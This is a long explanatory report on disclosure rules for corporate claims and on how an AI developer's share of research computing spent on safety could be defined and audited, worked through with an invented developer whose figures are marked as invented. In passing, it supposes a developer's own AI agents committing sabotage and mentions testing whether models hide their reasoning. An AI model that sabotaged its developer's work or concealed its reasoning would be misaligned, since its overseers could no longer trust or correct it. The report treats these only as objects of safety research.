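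### AI washing

*AI washing* usually means exaggerating how much a company uses AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use AI and its clients' data to predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that it didn't have the capabilities it advertised. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

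Later cases involved more money. In April 2025, American prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers completed the purchases by hand.

These cases are more like DWS's than like a dispute over safety spending. In each, a company allegedly didn't do something it said it did, and investigators can look for the missing system or for the people doing the system's work. A developer accused of inflating its safety share would normally have real safety researchers and experiments, so the dispute would be about which experiments count as safety work.

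The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces rules against deceptive claims to American consumers, could challenge safety claims more directly. In September 2026 it confirmed an inquiry into AI developers. To challenge a safety claim as deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It would not have to show that the developer intended to mislead them. A claim that a chatbot is safe for children would meet this test more easily than a claim about the percentage of research computing used for safety, which few customers consider when they choose a chatbot.

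### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI never gave its superintelligence team the 20 per cent of computing power it had pledged in July 2023, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His statement is consistent with Fortune's report but doesn't show how much computing power the team received.

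The pledge is more specific than most corporate promises about safety, but people have read it in different ways. Haykel's *The Case For AI Security Tax Incentives & How They Could Work* describes it as 20 per cent of OpenAI's "compute budget", which would grow as the company did. OpenAI's own wording covers only what it had "secured" by July 2023. "Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI could already use, or also those it had ordered for later.

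Timing is another problem. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured came to 100 units, so it owed 20. If it had to provide them evenly over the pledge's four years, it would have owed about 4 units by May 2024, when it disbanded the team. If it could provide them at any time, it would have owed nothing yet and would still have until July 2027. The pledge also didn't necessarily require OpenAI to keep the same team, so it could count suitable research elsewhere in the company.

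To prove a breach, someone would need a record of what OpenAI had secured in July 2023, a rule for which research counts, and job records up to the deadline. A breach alone would not prove fraud. An investor would usually have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise or knew that it couldn't. Internal budgets from July 2023 with no computing power set aside for the team would be strong evidence. In the Mercer case, the Australian court asked whether the company had reasonable grounds for what it said about the future, a test that is easier for the accuser to meet. Mercer lacked those grounds because its own policies allowed what it had promised to avoid.

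Few people were in a position to sue. OpenAI was privately held, so it had no public shareholders. Private investors and the SEC can also sue over fraud, but they would have to show that the pledge mattered to people who bought shares, and some investors might have been pleased to see the chips go to products instead. Researchers who joined the team because of the pledge would have a more personal complaint, but a public announcement isn't normally part of an employment contract. Members of the public who cared most about the research had no obvious claim.

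More people could challenge a similar statement today. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and investors can generally recover losses caused by a material misstatement in an IPO filing without proving intent to mislead. But Anthropic published the 6 per cent figure in a post, and investors who sue over a statement outside the filing usually have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A California law in force since January 2026 also forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer with clear criteria and good records would have a strong defence.

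Tax law could be another way to enforce accurate figures. Haykel proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Only developers that spend more on this research than in the previous year and publish their findings could claim it. A developer that inflated its safety spending would then be making a false claim to the tax authorities, who can inspect its accounts. The reward may be too small to attract many developers. In Haykel's example, a company spends $40 million on qualifying research and can exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, this saves $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of what it spent. The qualifying areas also include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, so a developer could claim the credit for much work it would have done for its customers anyway.

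## Mandatory reporting and its retreat in Europe and the United States

Penalties for misleading claims can push companies into silence, but a law can require them to report. There is good evidence that some reporting mandates have changed what companies do. Since 2025, however, the European Union has sharply cut back its main sustainability reporting law and the SEC has stopped defending its climate rule, just as governments were writing their first disclosure laws for AI.

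### What companies did when they had to report

In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. Saeri and colleagues cite this rule as evidence that mandatory reporting works, because the affected companies then cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers.

The estimate compares 24 British companies with about 100 listed elsewhere in the EU, from 2009 to 2018. If emissions had fallen by 12 per cent at the British companies and 4 per cent at the others, the estimated effect of the law would be a cut of about 8 per cent. Factories covered by the EU's carbon market already had to report verified emissions to a public register, so emissions were measured the same way before and after the law. The law required each company to report the total for its factories where investors would see it.

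The effect may not have lasted. The gap between the two groups opened in the first two years and then closed, so the law may only have brought forward cuts that other companies made later. The register also covers only direct emissions at European sites, which a company could reduce by buying in electricity or moving production abroad. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019), a separate study of the same law, estimates a cut of about 16 per cent, twice as large, using different data that included emissions companies disclosed voluntarily. Because the estimates differ so much, they are better evidence that emissions fell than of the size of the fall.

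The second mandate came in 2010, after the explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine. Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety violations in their financial reports and to announce within four business days any inspector's order warning of imminent danger. As in Britain, the information was already public, because the federal mine regulator had published inspection results on its website since 2000. But readers who wanted a company's overall record had to find each of its mines and add up the violations.

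*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't. After the disclosure rule took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent at the SEC-reporting owners' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by about 13 per cent. As safety improved, coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

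One objection is that the disaster itself might have frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this with a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and the two groups responded to it in the same way. They also checked whether inspectors had started recording serious violations as minor ones that owners didn't have to report, but minor citations did not rise. The injury result is a little less secure because mines report their own injuries, and the investors who sued Massey alleged that it had understated them. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also finds that citations, injuries and productivity fell.

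Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent, and mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such announcements. Funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible sold the most. The market reacted more strongly to orders that companies announced than to those that appeared only on the regulator's website.

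This is encouraging for AI disclosure, because much of what is known about AI incidents and tests is similarly scattered across model cards, blog posts and news stories. A law that made developers collect their incidents in one annual filing would be much like the mining rule. A law on safety spending would be less certain to help. Developers would probably report spending a higher share on safety, but they could raise that share by relabelling jobs, because spending is an input rather than an outcome.

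### The European directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, was much more ambitious than either of these rules. It covered listed companies and any large company that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees, according to the law firm Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The first group, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, published reports in 2025 covering 2024.

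Under double materiality, these companies had to report anything that passed either the financial or the impact test. An AI developer whose prospectus warns of catastrophe would find it hard to claim that its safety research fails the impact test. The directive also required limited assurance of the whole sustainability statement, so a company couldn't have only its energy figures checked.

The detailed rules are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), drafted by the advisory body EFRAG. The standards have no topic for AI safety, but a company that finds an important impact outside the listed topics must still report on it, using the general rules for policies, actions, metrics and targets.

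One of those general rules comes closer to a mandatory safety spending figure than anything in the ISSB standards. The original version, reproduced in EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025), required a company whose action plan needed significant spending to state how much it was currently allocating, how this related to the amounts in its financial statements, and how much it would allocate in future.

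The 2026 revision of the standards kept the rule. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 2 General Disclosures* (2026), a company discloses the "significant financial resources" it allocated to its key actions during the year and names the lines in its accounts that include the money. For future spending, it now needs to give only an indicative range. If it also committed significant resources other than money, such as staff time, it may report those in their own units.

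Suppose a developer covered by the directive identifies sabotage by its own AI agents as a serious impact. It spends €60 million in a year on research to detect sabotage, and its accounts show €2 billion of research and development costs. The developer would have to report the €60 million, identify the research and development line as the one that includes it, and perhaps forecast €80 million to €120 million for the next two years. Readers could then work out that 3 per cent of research and development spending went to this problem.

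The rule, however, lets the company decide which actions are "key" and which amounts are significant, and it allows several actions to be combined into one total. The rule does not define safety work, so two developers could report very different amounts for the same research. Each figure would also cover one programme rather than all safety spending, unless the developer presented its whole safety effort as a single action.

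The revision also removed a useful requirement from the rule on actions, which had asked companies to report progress, where applicable, on action plans they had disclosed in earlier years. Companies must still report progress towards their targets, but the standards describe targets as outcome-oriented. A company that promised researchers 20 per cent of its chips might therefore argue that it does not have to report progress, because it promised an input rather than an outcome.

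### How Europe cut the directive back

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of simplifications called Omnibus I. The first part, known as "stop the clock", postponed reporting by two years for companies due to start with their 2025 or 2026 figures, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*. This gave lawmakers time to change the rules before most companies had used them.

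The second part limited reporting to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A machine maker with 400 employees and €80 million in turnover was covered before and is now exempt. The EU applied the same size test to Taxonomy reporting, according to CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*. The change to who must report took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

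The employee threshold suits AI badly because developers need chips more than they need staff. A developer with 900 employees and €2 billion in sales would be exempt however dangerous its models were. American developers come under a separate test for foreign groups, based on European sales. Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026) gives the main threshold as €450 million of turnover within the EU, with a further threshold of €200 million. The largest American developers could plausibly exceed both thresholds, while a smaller rival with an equally capable model might not.

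The third part shortened the standards. The Commission adopted the revised version on 3 July 2026, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected before the review period ended on 4 September, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). Companies must use the revised version for 2027 and may use it for 2026. It has over 60 per cent fewer mandatory data points and over 70 per cent fewer in total, according to a notice from PANA, the Polish audit regulator, *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026).

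Some of the new wording could make it easier for developers to leave out a safety spending figure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) explains that companies may now omit certain information that could seriously harm their commercial position. Developers would be likely to try this exemption, since Anthropic already treats information about its computing power as commercially sensitive. The new text also bars companies, with some exceptions, from reporting immaterial information, which the old draft only allowed them to omit. A reluctant developer would therefore have a better excuse for leaving out a figure it considered immaterial.

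The EU reform also removed the original directive's option of moving later from limited to reasonable assurance. Limited assurance remains compulsory, with an EU standard for it due by 1 July 2027, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive published* reports that the EU has also dropped its plan for industry-specific standards. An industry standard would have been the obvious place to define safety spending for AI developers.

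### The arguments over the cutback

The main argument for the cutback is cost, including the cost to companies that the directive never covered. A carmaker that has to report on its supply chain will send questionnaires to a supplier with 50 employees, which then has to answer slightly different questions from every customer. To limit this, the reform capped the information that large companies can demand from suppliers with up to 1,000 employees, according to *Omnibus package* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator.

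EFRAG estimated that its shorter standards would save reporting companies €3.7 billion from 2027 to 2031, about a third of what they would otherwise spend. With savings for their suppliers, the total is about €4.7 billion. The European Commission notes that these estimates are for EFRAG's draft, which the Commission later changed.

Nobody put a comparable figure on what readers would lose. EFRAG concluded that the changes would not significantly affect them, but it assessed the benefits of reporting mainly in words because they are hard to quantify. Comparing €4.7 billion with a written description will tend to favour cutting requirements. The British and American evidence suggests that the benefits can be real, since even repeating public information in a more prominent place was followed by lower emissions and fewer injuries. But those mandates covered only a few precise numbers, so they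 don't show that a company would behave worse if it had to disclose several hundred fewer items.

The case for fewer data points therefore seems stronger than the case for exempting so many companies. A shorter report may be more useful, because companies can hide an important number among unimportant ones. But a company with 900 employees can still poison a river, and reports from larger polluters don't help the people living nearby.

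The cost argument would be weaker against a rule on AI safety spending, because the rule would apply to a few very large developers and require only a small number of figures from them and nothing from their suppliers. The argument about commercial harm would be stronger, because rivals might learn something from how a developer divides its computing power, although a percentage would reveal much less than the total.

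### The American climate rules

The SEC's climate rule of March 2024 was narrower than the European directive and used only financial materiality. Large listed companies would have had to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they bought if these were material to investors, and eventually obtain assurance for the reported figures. The SEC dropped an earlier proposal to include emissions from suppliers and customers.

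Unlike the British rule, the American rule covered spending. A company with a climate target or transition plan would have had to describe the material expenditures that resulted from it. Companies would also have had to report the costs of severe weather in a note to their accounts once these reached 1 per cent of pre-tax profit or loss, so a company with a pre-tax profit of $500 million would have had to report storm damage of $5 million or more. The note would have been audited, which is a stronger check than the limited assurance Europe requires.

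Supporters of the SEC's climate disclosure rule argued that investors needed comparable climate information and weren't getting it from voluntary reports. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, arguing that the SEC was using investor protection to make environmental policy, which Congress had not authorised it to do. The SEC suspended the rule within weeks of adopting it, while the courts considered the challenges, and companies never began reporting under it. After the change of administration, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule, which its acting chairman called costly and intrusive. The court later put the case on hold and left the SEC to decide whether to reconsider the rule or defend it again.

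California went further with two laws passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions starting in 2026, and to include those of their suppliers and customers starting in 2027. The assurance requirement rises from limited to reasonable in 2030. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to describe their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. Neither law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on reducing the risk.

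Both laws cover private companies as well as listed ones, which would matter for AI because some leading developers are private. Business groups challenged the laws as compelled speech under the First Amendment. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked SB 261 while the challenge continued but let SB 253 go ahead. A safety spending law could face the same objection. American courts tend to be more tolerant of laws that require factual and uncontroversial statements, so a law that required developers to report chip-hours under a precise definition would probably be easier to defend than one that required them to explain whether they spend enough.

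### What AI laws make developers disclose

Most of the main AI laws require developers to describe their procedures and report incidents, but none appears to require them to publish what they spend on safety.

California's SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, also requires disclosure. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These thresholds suit AI better than an employee count. Covered developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their model weights and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments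 of risks from models used internally.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would devote at least 10 per cent of its research computing to safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if it didn't. That would be a stronger commitment than OpenAI's 2023 pledge. But the requirement gives developers a reason to leave such numbers out.

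New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so a developer can prepare similar documents for both states. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could in time become a natural recipient of spending figures.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Saeri and colleagues point out that the act's disclosure duties cover notices to people who encounter AI systems and documents for regulators, but not public reports on the risks that companies face or create.

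The AI Act requires developers to include one figure about resources in their technical documentation, the computing power used to train the model. They don't have to report how much they used to test it or make it safer. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise to give the people responsible for systemic risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. A regulator could reasonably ask a signatory how much it provided, but the code doesn't set an amount or require signatories to publish what they provided.

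### Who checks the developers

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but California's legislature removed the requirement before passing the law. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers from 2028. Under today's arrangements, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI choose whether to admit evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators can publish.

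Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the people who would do such work. SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI systems, with some protection from injury lawsuits for developers whose systems passed. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as Vale could when it needed a declaration that its dam was stable. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. That would address part of the problem, since an auditor who approved everything could be reported to someone other than the client. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to report their safety spending.

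In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It doesn't require the companies to publish how much computing power they use for safety research. A company could ask its auditor to check the share of computing power it uses for that research, but it could also limit the audit to whether its controls exist.

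Audits could help verify spending figures even where the law doesn't mention spending. If an auditor in Illinois checks a developer against its own published framework, and that framework includes a clearly defined safety share, the auditor can test that figure.

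## How a safety spending figure could be defined: a worked example

An auditor can check a safety share only against a written definition, and no law or reporting standard yet contains one. This example uses Larkfield, an invented AI developer that has to write its own definition. Its numbers are also invented and are not estimates for any real company.

### One developer, two shares

In 2027 Larkfield used 1,000 units of computing power for research, where a unit is a million hours on a standard chip. It sorted every research job into one of three categories.

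| Category | Example | Units (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only | Testing whether a model hides its reasoning | 40 |
| Mixed-purpose | Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | 90 |
| Capability | Training a larger model | 870 |

The *strict share* counts only the safety-only work and is 4 per cent (40 ÷ 1,000). The *broad share* adds the mixed-purpose work and is 13 per cent (130 ÷ 1,000). Both figures are correct, but Larkfield's critics would probably quote the lower one and its press office the higher. Anthropic's rule, which counts evenly shared work as capability work, would give a figure in between. If 30 of the 90 mixed-purpose units leaned towards safety, Larkfield would report 7 per cent under that rule (70 ÷ 1,000).

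Suppose one of Larkfield's capability projects, which uses 10 units, teaches models to admit when they don't know an answer. This prevents some false answers and also improves the product, so the company could defend more than one label for the project.

| Label for the 10-unit project | Strict share (invented) | Broad share (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Mixed-purpose | 4 per cent | 14 per cent |
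| Safety-only | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |

Moving the project from capability to mixed-purpose changes only the broad share, and moving it from mixed-purpose to safety-only changes only the strict share. Reclassifying one project changes the strict share proportionally more, because 10 units are a quarter of the safety-only total but less than a tenth of the broad total. A reviewer who can check only one category should therefore check safety-only.

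In 2028 Larkfield's research computing doubles to 2,000 units, of which 60 are safety-only, 200 mixed-purpose and 1,740 capability. That is 50 per cent more safety-only computing than in 2027, but the strict share has fallen from 4 per cent to 3. If Larkfield needs a fixed amount of research to solve a known problem, the extra 20 units bring the solution closer, but if every increase in capability creates new problems to study, the falling share is more worrying. The broad share is still 13 per cent, so a reader who saw only that number would not know that the strict share had fallen.

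### Two figures for the same electricity

Companies that report their emissions face a similar choice over the electricity they buy. The GHG Protocol, the most widely used set of rules for corporate carbon accounting, has two methods for calculating the resulting emissions. Under the *location-based* method, a company multiplies the electricity it used by the local grid's average emissions per megawatt-hour. Under the *market-based* method, it uses the emissions rate of the electricity it has contracted to buy, and it can count renewable energy certificates. The owner of a wind farm gets one certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates and can sell it separately from the electricity.

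Suppose a factory uses 10,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its emissions are 4,000 tonnes by either method. The next year it uses the same amount of electricity but buys certificates for 7,500 megawatt-hours of wind power. Its location-based figure is still 4,000 tonnes, while its market-based figure falls to 1,000 tonnes if the other 2,500 megawatt-hours are counted at the grid's average emission rate. Someone who sees both figures can tell that the entire reduction came from certificates.

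The certificates might still have done some good if the money led someone to build another wind farm, but a company can also buy them from one that would have run anyway. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) found that certificates had made companies' progress look larger than it was. Without the reductions claimed through certificates, the companies' combined emissions from purchased electricity were not falling fast enough to match the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

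Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has required companies to report both figures wherever they can buy electricity under contracts or certificates of this kind. AI developers could likewise always publish the strict and broad shares together. If Larkfield relabelled 50 units of capability work as mixed-purpose, its broad share would rise from 13 per cent to 18 while its strict share stayed at 4. Readers who saw the gap widen would have reason to ask what Larkfield had added to the broad share.

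A developer that reports both shares would still be tempted to advertise the better one. The GHG Protocol lets a company choose which method to use for its emissions target, and a company that buys many certificates will prefer the market-based one. A rule for AI developers could require any target or advertisement that mentions one share to give the other beside it.

The two electricity figures measure different things, what the local power stations emitted and what the company paid for, whereas Larkfield's two shares are the lower and upper limits of a single figure, provided that it labelled its jobs honestly. A range of 4 to 13 per cent is too wide to be very informative, but Larkfield could narrow it for readers by itemising the mixed-purpose work: 50 units for instruction training, 25 for teaching models to refuse criminal requests, and 15 for security research. A reader who counts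 refusal training as safety work could then add those 25 units to the 40 and get 6.5 per cent.

### Base years and restatement

Larkfield's managers come to the same view of refusal training, and from 2028 they count it as safety-only. Refusal training used 50 units that year, so the change raises the safety-only total from 60 units to 110 and the strict share from 3 per cent to 5.5 per cent. This looks like an improvement on the 4 per cent that Larkfield published for 2027.

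In carbon accounting, a company measures its progress against a *base year*. Under the GHG Protocol, it must recalculate that year's emissions if they are significantly affected by buying or selling part of its business, changing its method or discovering an error. A steelmaker that sells a furnace removes that furnace's emissions from its base year, so it can't present the sale as a cut in emissions. It doesn't recalculate the base year if it just produces more steel.

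Larkfield has to restate 2027 in the same way.

| | 2027 as first published | 2027 restated | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only units (invented) | 40 | 65 | 110 |
| Mixed-purpose units (invented) | 90 | 65 | 150 |
| Capability units (invented) | 870 | 870 | 1,740 |
| Strict share | 4 per cent | 6.5 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| Broad share | 13 per cent | 13 per cent | 13 per cent |

The strict share fell from 6.5 per cent in 2027 to 5.5 per cent in 2028 under the new definition, and from 4 per cent to 3 per cent under the old one. It appears to rise, from 4 per cent to 5.5 per cent, only if the 2027 figure uses the old definition and the 2028 figure uses the new one.

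Restating can be harder for AI research than for steelmaking, because someone has to find the refusal training among the previous year's jobs. Larkfield can do this only if it recorded what each job did, not just that a job was "mixed-purpose".

### Proposals for classifying the work

Dean and Larsen's plan begins with a log of every job a company runs, which records the chip-hours used, the person responsible, the type of chip and the dates. For a research job, the log also identifies the code and data, any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, and the agent that started it. These links could be essential when one instruction from a researcher leads an agent to launch hundreds of experiments, since the purpose of each may be clear only from that instruction.

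Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people sort the jobs. It also estimates how much computing power sat idle, for instance in spare machines or new racks not yet in use. Some of the computing power that serves customers counts as capability work, because the company later trains its models on the conversations. In Dean and Larsen's example, this portion is 2 per cent of all computing power, half as much as the company uses for all its non-capability research.

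The company then publishes the totals, its method, the conversion ratios between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect a chief executive and board to check the figure more carefully themselves if they might be punished for a false one.

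Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This is a prediction about a proposed system, and its relevance to safety spending depends on what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. The scheme is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research. Larkfield's capability and mixed-purpose work together come to 960 units under the original 2027 definition, and 6 per cent of that is about 58 units. An error of this size would be tolerable for enforcing a limit on capability research, but it is larger than the entire 40 units of safety-only work. If the error were instead 6 per cent of the safety-only total, the strict share would be between 3.8 and 4.2 per cent, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

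Dean and Larsen's strict rule for mixed-purpose work has the same bias towards its purpose, and under it Larkfield would report its strict share. But they accept that they can't define such work precisely, and they think the exact definition isn't that important as long as companies can't use the remaining computing power to advance capabilities much. An inexact definition is reasonable for a limit on capabilities, but less so when the remainder is the published figure. The remainder also includes work that serves neither safety nor capabilities, such as a study of how AI affects wages, so a definition of safety spending would need a fourth category for it.

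Westover and Sheffield, who proposed a definition of capabilities activities in the same month, also prefer to overcount capability. Overcounting is the safer mistake when the aim is to slow AI development, because restricting some harmless research does less harm than failing to restrict dangerous research. It also lowers the safety share, so readers can treat the strict figure as a minimum.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is what regulators should count when a law applies only to AI models whose development exceeded a certain cost or amount of computing power. It proposes counting everything that went into developing a model, except activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society and that don't make the model more capable. Without this exemption, a developer close to the threshold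 could avoid regulation by testing its model less.

Their examples of exempt work are removing child abuse material from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They would probably approve of how Larkfield reclassified its refusal training. Dean and Larsen's test might exclude some of that training if it also made the model better at understanding requests. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to give an auditable justification for each activity in an itemised report. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as companies do when they claim no significant harm under the EU Taxonomy.

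Labelling work as safety would lower the total that counts towards a legal threshold and raise a company's published safety share. If regulators used one set of labels for both purposes, developers would have two reasons to stretch the definition of safety, though a single audit could cover both uses.

Counting everything matters just as much for the total that Larkfield divides by. Casper and colleagues criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that recommend leaving out abandoned branches of a project. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned. If Larkfield left 300 units of abandoned capability experiments out of its total, its strict share would rise from 4 per cent to 5.7 per cent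 (40 ÷ 700) without any change in its safety work.

A developer that wanted to mislead people could still misclassify work or move it outside the count under any of these proposals, so they all need an independent check.

### Money and staff beside computing power

Larkfield pays $2 million for each unit of computing power and an average of $1 million a year for each of its 1,000 research staff. People who work on several kinds of project divide their time between the categories. For 2027, on the original definition, its research resources were:

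| | Safety-only | Mixed-purpose | Capability | Strict share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (invented units) | 40 | 90 | 870 | 4 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Staff (invented full-time posts) | 120 | 180 | 700 | 12 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Money (invented, $ million) | 200 | 360 | 2,440 | 6.7 per cent | 18.7 per cent |

Larkfield could truthfully say that 4, 6.7, 12, 13, 18.7 or 30 per cent of its research resources went to safety, depending on which resource it measured and which definition it used. The strict staff share is three times the strict computing share because Larkfield's safety researchers spend much of their time reading model outputs and designing small tests, while its capability researchers run very large experiments.

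The source of a company's data can also make the measures diverge. Casper and colleagues point out that data written by people is expensive but needs no computing power, while data generated by machines is cheap but needs a lot. Suppose Larkfield pays biologists $50 million to write test questions about dangerous experiments. The strict share of money rises from 6.7 to 8.2 per cent (250 ÷ 3,050), while the shares of computing power and staff don't change. If an AI model had written the questions instead, the computing share would have risen and the money share would have changed much less.

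For this reason, Casper and colleagues want separate legal thresholds for cost and computing power. Each measure can also help reveal errors in the other. A company that buys answers from another developer's model may not know how much computing power they took, but its invoice shows what they cost.

If Larkfield could publish only one of the three, computing power would probably be the best choice, because it limits how many experiments the company can run and the job logs already record it. Staff time may become less informative as AI does more of the research. According to Soni, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and a count of human researchers would leave out their work. Money has the advantage that auditors already check a company's total spending.

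### What the preparer has to state

Whoever prepares the figure should give readers enough information to recalculate it from the same records. At a minimum, this means stating:

- *Boundary.* Larkfield includes all research computing at the company and its subsidiaries, whether it owns or rents the chips, and includes experiments that failed. It leaves out computing that serves customers, unless it trains on the results, and idle chips. If it had counted 80 units of idle chips in the total, the strict share would have been 3.7 per cent.
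- *Period.* The figure covers every week from 1 January to 31 December, so a quiet month for large training runs can't distort it much.
- *Categories.* Each has a written definition, examples of what belongs in it and a rule for jobs that serve neither safety nor capability.
- *Mixed-purpose work.* Larkfield publishes both shares and lists the main kinds of mixed-purpose work with an amount for each. It does not divide a single job between categories, because researchers could choose the fractions to suit themselves.
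- *Reconciliation to the accounts.* Larkfield's research computing and salaries cost $3.0 billion, and the research and development line in its accounts is $3.4 billion. The other $400 million paid for offices, software and equipment that it did not classify.
- *Changes since last time.* Larkfield explains any new definition, gives the reason for it and restates earlier years, as it did for refusal training.

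Companies will have to estimate some of these amounts. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates if the company documents its method, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no market price. They also want regulators to update the counting rules often, perhaps every three or six months, because AI methods change quickly. An annual safety share would then need several restatements a year, so it would be better to introduce the changes together each January.

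### How safety work differs from emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide is a physical quantity. Companies often calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, but two people with the same fuel bills and method should get the same answer. Chip-hours are physical too, so Larkfield's 1,000 units are no harder to verify than a factory's electricity use. But deciding that 40 of those units were for safety requires judging why someone ran the jobs and what the jobs could achieve.

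Better rules can make these judgements more consistent. Larkfield could have two teams sort the same 200 jobs separately, then publish how often they agreed. If they gave the same label to 190 jobs, an auditor would have clear criteria to work with. If they agreed on only 120, Larkfield should rewrite the definitions before anyone relies on its figure.

The purpose of research can also change after Larkfield has reported it. Suppose its safety team invents a way to find the cause of a model's mistakes, and a year later another team uses it to make the model much better at programming. A factory's emissions for last year, by contrast, don't depend on what it does this year. The simplest rule is probably to keep the original label, since Larkfield could not have known about the later use, and to disclose important cases separately. Larkfield would count further work on the method as mixed-purpose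 or capability spending.

There are also far fewer AI developers than companies with emissions. A May 2026 Epoch AI analysis covers the five frontier developers with the most resources, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no great estimate of how much computing power each one uses. With so few companies, analysts can't work out what safety share is normal, as they can for emissions by comparing hundreds of cement makers. One developer that leaves failed experiments out of its total can noticeably distort the industry average. But a regulator could read all five reports in full and question each company about its doubtful cases, which no regulator could do for every company that reports emissions.

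Developers are also likely to be more protective of the details. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist accepts that publishing an internal measure of its models' progress shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but he decided that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic made the opposite choice when it redacted much of METR's evidence. A competitor that copied Anthropic's methods would increase the danger as well as take its customers, so Anthropic has a stronger reason for secrecy than most factories have for hiding their emissions.

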